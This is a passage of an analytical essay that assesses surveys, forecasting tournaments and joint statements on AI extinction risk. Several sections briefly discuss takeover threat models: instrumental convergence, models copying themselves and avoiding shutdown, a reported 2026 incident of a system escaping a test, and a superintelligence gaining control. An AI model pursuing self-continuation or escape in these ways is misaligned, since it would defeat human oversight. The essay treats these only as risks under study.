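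Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objects that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be capable of or when. One version did name a broad mechanism, loss of control, and the answers differed only slightly. Most respondents may already have had loss of control in mind, or they may have had no particular mechanism in mind and given much the same number regardless of the wording.

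Other critics object to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy, the grant maker that Karnofsky once helped lead, paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Both funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. She has also written at length about the counterarguments to AI risk.

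It seems unlikely that the team distorted its results. A funder can still influence which questions researchers ask, though this survey asked about much besides extinction. When 1,345 respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. The 5% figure got the headlines partly because journalists chose to emphasize it.

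### The 85% who did not respond

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. With a response rate of 15%, the bias could in principle be very large. On the first direct question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, to 92%, if they would all have given at least 10%.

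The 47% figure that AI Impacts reported would be far too high if worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as others. Suppose that 3,100 of 10,000 researchers would give at least 10%, and that 23% of them respond, compared with 11.5% of the other 6,900. The survey would get 713 answers from the first group and about 794 from the second. This would match the reported results, a 15% response rate with 47% of respondents giving at least 10%, although the true share was 31%.

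People who choose to take part because of the subject can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University before a discussion of the risk. They answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers, and their mean was 50.5%. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that people who worry about AI go to events about it.

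Grace thinks nothing similar happened in the AI Impacts surveys, for several reasons. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have known they would be asked about extinction. If the subject put unconcerned researchers off, many should have quit when they reached it, but 95% of those who answered anything got to the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Far fewer than 2,778 people answered each extinction question because of the random assignment, not because respondents skipped them, as some critics had assumed.

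Some bias remains. Grace thinks researchers who specialize in AI safety were probably more likely to respond. However, only about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so specialists cannot have dominated the results. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had gone to college in Asia also responded less often, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was higher, at 10%, so having more of them would have raised the figures. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face who ignored her invitation, suspected the survey attracted junior people. But junior and senior respondents gave similar probabilities for an extremely bad outcome.

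Dietterich, for example, stayed away because of his opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to say why. Only 12 did, and 2 of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, but 12 people are too few to show how common that is.

Other surveys have had the same problem, often to a greater degree. The University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had a higher rate of about 20%, with 524 answers from 2,652 invitations. It used the same five outcomes as AI Impacts, and the median probability given to "extremely bad" was 2%. That is some evidence that the true figure is below 5%, although AI Impacts' 2016 survey also found 5%.

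### Five percent from people who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best evidence against non-response bias comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The survey gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of "very little," and the topic having come up in conversation a few times as an example of "a little." People who chose one of these two answers had thought too little about the danger to have taken the survey in order to warn of it, yet their median probability of extinction or comparable disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

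This answers the charge that a worried minority produced the result. The answer is incomplete, because people who find the subject silly have also given it little thought, and some of them may have declined to take part. But the invitation did not mention risk, so few of them would have declined for that reason.

The same evidence makes it harder to say what knowledge the 5% reflects. By Kahneman and Klein's test, even years of thought would not make intuitions about extinction reliable, and these respondents gave their first guess. Many of them may have answered 5% to mean that extinction is unlikely but that they cannot rule it out.

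Two other results suggest that many respondents did not mean their estimates as warnings. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. When the team asked 671 people to what extent concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely." Unlike Hinton, who chose to speak out, a typical respondent gave a small probability in answer to a survey question.

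Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of the 2024 paper that the median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and respondents brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years. Such a large change might have affected their estimate of the danger if they had based it on how they expected the technology to develop. Perhaps they thought the timing made no difference, or perhaps the 5% was never closely connected to what they knew about AI.

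Still, someone who has never thought about extinction may know a great deal that bears on it. An engineer who has never considered whether a new kind of bridge might collapse can give a better first guess than a passerby. Grace claims only that the survey disproves something people used to say, that nobody who works in AI was worried about existential risk. If true, that would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The survey shows it is false even if 5% is only a rough expression of doubt.

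AI researchers' knowledge is more relevant to some of the other questions. In 2023 the team asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for, which may differ from what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. These answers received far less attention than the 5% figure, but they are much closer to expert testimony because they are judgments about how well present methods work.

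### Two dates for nearly the same event

The surveys' forecasts of what AI will be able to do show how much a question's wording can matter. In 2023 the team asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, would be feasible. They asked others about the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second should come no later than the first, or very soon after it. These are the years by which respondents as a group gave each an even chance:

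| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. People can cite 2047 to argue that AI researchers expect to be overtaken soon, or 2116 to argue the opposite.

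Even changing the form of the answer had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated how likely a development was within a given number of years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17 years.

The published dates also depend on choices the team made after the survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs and then averaged the curves. Both steps require judgment, as Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

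Some of the forecasts have already turned out too slow. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, found by its AI agents. The forecast allowed for an early solution, so one success does not refute it, but it does show that researchers can misjudge the pace of their own technology, which they know far better than the chance of extinction.

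Probabilities of extinction may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X." AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them might be smaller. Grace adds that she knows of only one time the effect has appeared, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. She also doubts that people who wrote 5% meant a tiny fraction of 1%, because many others gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe they all meant something tiny. That is a reasonable defense of the answers as honest reports of what people thought, but it does not show that they are good estimates. Superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting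 tournaments, gave a median below 1%.

### Does knowledge lead to concern?

The 5% median might understate the risk if respondents who know the arguments give higher estimates than those who don't. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or comparable disempowerment. Field (2025) looked for the same link in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by testing AI experts' knowledge of AI safety research.

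Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of those invited were authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. The 111 respondents also included AI safety researchers from the fellowship program in which Field did the project. Field asked the respondents how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

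Many respondents knew little about the field's basic ideas. One of these is instrumental convergence, the name for Hinton's point that systems with almost any goal have reason to stay in operation and gain control. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of the term or knew only the name, and 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight. This supports the AI researcher's claim in *New Scientist* that colleagues were often ignorant of the arguments.

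People who were less familiar with these ideas tended to be less worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The link is weaker than it looks from those percentages. Only about two dozen respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so 15% of them is three or four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so that knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that 5% may come from the safety researchers, who made up about a tenth of the sample and were both well informed and very worried.

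The direction of causation is also unclear. People who learn the arguments may find them convincing, just as people who study medicine come to take infections more seriously. Or people who are already worried about AI may go on to read about it, while those who think the danger is absurd see no reason to. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their own respondents.

In a small experiment within Field's survey, respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned of dangers from technology, including one by Russell about AI, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. If people were unconcerned mainly because they did not know the arguments, reading a warning should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to show that the texts had any effect.

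This is weak evidence against the first reading, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading is not enough to learn a field. A better test would be to choose AI researchers at random, pay them to study the arguments on both sides for several weeks, and see whether their estimates changed. If the estimates rose, that would be a reason to prefer the 9% estimate from those who had thought most about the question to the 5% estimate from everyone else. Without such a test, the higher figure may only reflect who chooses to study the subject.

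## AI experts against trained forecasters: the 2022 tournament on existential risk

Few of the researchers in those surveys had any record as forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent his career looking for people who have one. For about two decades he asked political specialists to put probabilities on events such as wars and changes of government, then checked their forecasts against what happened. He found that specialists did no better at long range than newspaper readers. From 2011 he entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency. A small group did much better than the rest, year after year, and Tetlock called the top 2% superforecasters. Few of them specialized in the subjects they forecast. They drew on many kinds of information, thought in probabilities and changed their minds readily.

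Even if superforecasters can beat specialists on politics, they may not beat AI scientists on extinction risk from AI. They earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years and had plenty of precedents. Human extinction has no precedent, and the questions about it run to 2100.

### How the tournament worked

In 2022 Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two kinds of expert together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October, just before ChatGPT's release. Slightly more than half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mainly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate.

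Participants made their own forecasts, then argued about them in teams and wrote up their reasons. The organizers gave prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could score short-run questions once the outcomes were known. For anything after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. A forecaster might give extinction a 1% chance and guess that the superforecasters' median will be 0.5% and the experts' 4%. The organizers could check the two guesses as soon as the tournament ended.

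Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to work out the truth oneself. In earlier tests, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method worked as well as ordinary scoring. But someone can also score well just by knowing how the other forecasters think. Hadshar, in an account of the AI results written with the institute, reports that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. However, that top fifth was only five people, and the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. The superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

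### An eightfold gap

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause each:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
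| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' 3% is close to the 5% that AI Impacts found in its surveys. The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the experts'. As with any forecast of extinction, humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence of which group was right.

The two groups agreed on questions where the past was a guide. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander (2023) points out that both gave sensible and similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events that had never happened, and the gap in percentage points was widest for AI.

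The table is a poor comparison of AI scientists with forecasters, because only about 30 AI experts answered these questions and some may have known little about machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, told readers of the website LessWrong that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. The organizers apparently chose experts who had respectable publications related to one of the risks. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) raise two further problems. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may well have been the ones who took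 the subject most seriously.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of discussion left neither side materially persuaded by the other, despite financial incentives to persuade. They find this hard to explain if participants were patiently weighing the evidence, and easier to explain if people look for confirmation of their existing views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

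Participants gave more mundane explanations. They had to argue with anonymous strangers in comment threads. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thin.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with one question and better conditions. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or by others in effective altruism. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Both groups read, talked on video calls and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant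 31.

The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These changes were small, and persuasion explained little of them. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

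Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the reason they disagreed. They also gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Nothing the participants expected to learn this decade would resolve most of their disagreement.

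The skeptics said that demonstrations of this kind, not theoretical arguments, would persuade them. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, though escaping from a test is weaker evidence than surviving attempts to shut the system down.

The two groups did disagree about how fast the world can change. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens, the concerned gave a median date of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that things usually change slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The airplane analogy had the same problem of choosing a reference class, and eighty hours of work did not settle it here. The concerned were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One commenter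 on the institute's summary suggested that they had no choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the historical record.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, halve the population or lead to very low human well-being within the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many skeptics also did not find their own estimates reassuring. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote.

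### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Among them, the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but neither beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue.

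On AI, both groups were too cautious. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

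| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts considered the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. On that evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now favor the experts by nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but this counts the same surprise several times, because whatever made AI better at competition problems probably helped with exams too.

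The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Since the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI, some of their success there may come from a general tendency to expect a lot of new technology.

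The institute had hoped to use participants' short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to believe. But the correlations between that accuracy and participants' estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

### Forecasts that events overtook

In 2025 the institute began a larger, three-year project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy institute staff, along with 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel expected much less than the heads of the leading laboratories were predicting.

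One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The panel put the chance at 60% by 2040, or about 4 percentage points a year if spread evenly. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came almost exactly a year after the survey. The Olympiad is no longer much of a test either. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks at the July 2026 contest, including on the hardest problem, the kind that had defeated them a year earlier.

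The pattern continued in the spring. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected this figure to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic.

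Not every forecast has been too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, and by then it was already widely known that AI was advancing quickly.

The superforecasters have also changed their minds, as people with their reputation should. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, they raised their average by 0.39 in nine months, about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts, in 2047 rather than 2050, and expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028 rather than 2030. (Here AGI means an affordable system that beats nearly all professionals at desk work, and the dates assume that it arrives this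 century.)

### Does being wrong about progress mean being wrong about extinction?

These misses are a good reason to discount the 2022 superforecasters' views on what AI will be able to do and when. The AI experts did better, but they gave only a quarter of the probability to what happened, and the experts on the later panel gave little to an early Millennium Prize solution. Neither group has earned much deference on this kind of claim. A listener would do well to expect AI to gain a given ability sooner than either group predicts.

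It is tempting to go further and argue that the superforecasters thought extinction unlikely because they underestimated AI, so that the experts' higher figure must be nearer the truth. The superforecasters' own answers allow a check. After the tournament the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
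| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The top row is lower than the earlier medians because it covers only the people who answered this later survey.) The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI, so their view of AI's progress does affect how much risk they see. But it rose only to about 1%, a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption. The skeptics in the follow-up study are a clearer case, since they were 90% sure of very powerful AI this century and still put the risk at 0.12%.

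More recent figures show the same pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid enough for AI to match the best people at both mental and physical work. Fast progress should raise anyone's estimate of the risk, but it doesn't settle which estimate to start from. Someone who expected AI to advance quickly and stay under control would have scored just as well on the Olympiad question as someone who expected the same progress to kill everyone.

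A defender of the experts could say that the superforecasters wrongly doubted Olympiad gold because they assumed that the world changes slowly, and that they doubt extinction for the same reason. This is a reason to be less confident in their 0.38% estimate. But the assumption also made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. And the people who forecast best were no more worried than the rest, though one would expect them to be if the assumption explained the whole dispute.

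The two groups disagreed little about smaller disasters. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should ignore all such probabilities. They cite the tournament as evidence and call it the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read both groups' written reasons and found no quantitative models, only the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

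They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a probability can be justified in only a few ways. Two of these are similar past cases and an accepted theory, and AI has neither. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have watched thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. For AI, that leaves the forecaster's judgment, which a listener could accept if the forecaster had a good record.

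Narayanan and Kapoor's most original point is that no track record could ever be good enough to show that a forecaster estimates very small probabilities accurately. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. When such an event doesn't happen, as is nearly always the case, the second forecaster's penalty is only 0.0001 under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or a hundred million under the logarithmic score, the other common method. By the same arithmetic, detecting a forecaster who never went below 3%, the AI experts' median, would take roughly a million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and the tournament has scored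 38.

This makes it unsurprising that the institute found no correlation, and it weakens any appeal to a track record in support of any p(doom). Specialists did not forecast worse than superforecasters in this tournament, which also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that people who put any stock in these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' because research shows that specialists forecast worse.

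The essay is less convincing on bias. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the kind of person who goes into AI and the status that a high p(doom) brings in some circles. They set aside reasons why forecasters might understate it, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a policy choice, as is NASA's usual rule for a launch, which puts the burden on those who want to go ahead. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger.

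Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers end up relying on words like "negligible," which are also estimates, but vaguer. Hickman worked on the tournament's follow-up before moving to the forecasting site Metaculus. Her example is Metaculus's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24. The example supports forecasting in general, but it is weaker evidence for forecasts of existential risk, because wars have precedents and that question had a deadline a year away. Her more persuasive argument is that the level of p(doom) matters less than what would change it, because a government can watch for those events, and the cruxes from the follow-up study list them.

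Another suggestion is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure when knowledge is limited. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides hidden. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and anyone who says "a third" is hiding how little they know. An AI expert who gave a range like this would describe their knowledge more accurately, though for extinction the honest range might be too wide to be much help.

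Narayanan and Kapoor worry that multiplying a probability that has no method behind it by the world's population could justify almost any policy. With eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38% implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives. They want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. The tournament's organizers asked participants a more modest question, how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the various catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the danger from it differed by about a factor of eight.

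## Joint statements and a joint report: the 2023 extinction statement and the International AI Safety Report

People can agree on a priority while disagreeing about the odds, as the tournament's participants did. The organizers of the best-known joint warning about AI made use of this. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

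### What a signature commits a person to

The Center displays 50 leading signatories and labels 29 of them "AI Scientists" and 21 "Other Notable Figures." Twelve of the 29 worked for companies, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The 21 include a congressman, a climate scientist, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center pointed out that the signatories included authors of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Leaders of Meta, where LeCun then worked, had not signed.

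The sentence contains no probability, mechanism or date. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction amounts to about eight million expected deaths, slightly more than the roughly seven million Covid-19 deaths that countries have reported to the World Health Organization. Someone with that estimate could reasonably sign, and so could Hinton, whose estimate was above 50%. One signatory might fear a system that escapes control next year, while another might fear a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus in 2090.

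The Center went further in its own headline, saying that the scientists had warned of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War." That is a factual claim about how the two risks compare in size, but the signatories had committed themselves only to a policy claim about how much priority each deserves.

To rank AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a person also needs to know something about those two risks. Some signatories did, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and several professors who study pandemics. But few people know both AI and the other risks well, and signatories didn't have to discuss the comparison with each other before signing.

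The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted experts to know how many others shared the concern. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it hoped to bring the subject into the "Overton window," the range of opinions people can express without seeming eccentric. If scientists had been keeping quiet out of embarrassment, their silence was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. In the earlier example, one scientist's silence lowered the listener's estimate of the danger from 1% to about 0.6%. If embarrassment silences half of those who would otherwise have warned, the estimate falls only to about 0.8%. Similarly, a signature added after Hinton's and Bengio's is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because joining them takes little courage and perhaps little thought.

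A petition also has no response rate. The first 350 or so signatures equal about 2% of the 18,459 published authors whom AI Impacts could reach by email, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have signed. But the list shows that some of the people who know AI best are worried enough about extinction to want governments to work on it.

### Replies from other researchers

On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard works at the AI research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan later wrote the essay with Kapoor against using extinction probabilities in policy. They argued that any harm a rogue AI might do is likely to come much sooner from a person using AI. They also distrusted the executives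 who had signed. They wrote that such people want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters," and argued that rules against future rogue systems could entrench the companies that already led the field.

That is a good reason to discount the executives' signatures, but not the professors'. The point about human misuse conflicts less with the statement than it appears to, because "extinction from AI" can include extinction that people cause with AI.

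Lazar and colleagues believed that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Their main argument was that governments should therefore deal first with harms already under way. But the urgency of a distant danger depends on how long the remedy takes. If reliable control methods need 20 years of research and superintelligence is 15 years away, the work should have begun five years ago. AI researchers know something about how hard those methods are to develop, so this part of the dispute over priorities calls for their expertise.

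Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues also dispute the danger itself in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They grant that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity but consider it extremely unlikely. One of the four is a Google vice president and the other three belong to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works, so they almost certainly know the case for concern.

Their reasoning starts from past extinctions. One species wipes out another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and today's AI does none of these. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only once machines ran the mines, ships, power plants and chip factories. Richards and colleagues call each major step toward an automated economy a checkpoint, at which people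 could see the danger growing and intervene.

The checkpoints are useful because they show governments what to watch. However, the argument works only if people would stop at one even though automating the next industry would be profitable, and if a system that still needed people would show its intentions. It also covers only extinction, and a system that needs people alive might still take control from them. To show that the more intelligent species does not always win, they cite the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian period, which may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species. But this example offers little reassurance, because the plants did any such harm without intelligence or hostility.

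Richards and colleagues' last argument is that attention is limited. An asteroid could destroy humanity, but people spend little on deflecting asteroids because a large impact is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Someone who accepts this reasoning will decide whether to sign the statement based on their own estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, since the statement gives none. Neither group of critics disputes the signatories' view that extinction from AI is possible.

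### From a priority to a prohibition

Both replies also asked why people who feared extinction were not demanding a halt. Lazar and colleagues said that company leaders who thought the danger was imminent should shut down their data centers. Richards and colleagues suspected that most AI researchers would reject anything so drastic, and took this as a sign that those researchers did not really think the threat was likely.

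In October 2025 Hinton and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. One signatory explained in Asia Times that this differed from the temporary pause an open letter had sought in 2023. The ban would cover only superintelligence, so a signatory could support it and still welcome today's AI.

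This statement calls for much more than the 2023 sentence, but it sensibly leaves scientists to judge whether anyone can control a superintelligent system and the public to decide whether it wants one. It also puts the burden of proof on the builders. Its weakness is the condition for lifting the ban, because nobody has specified how many scientists make a broad consensus, which scientists count or what evidence should persuade them.

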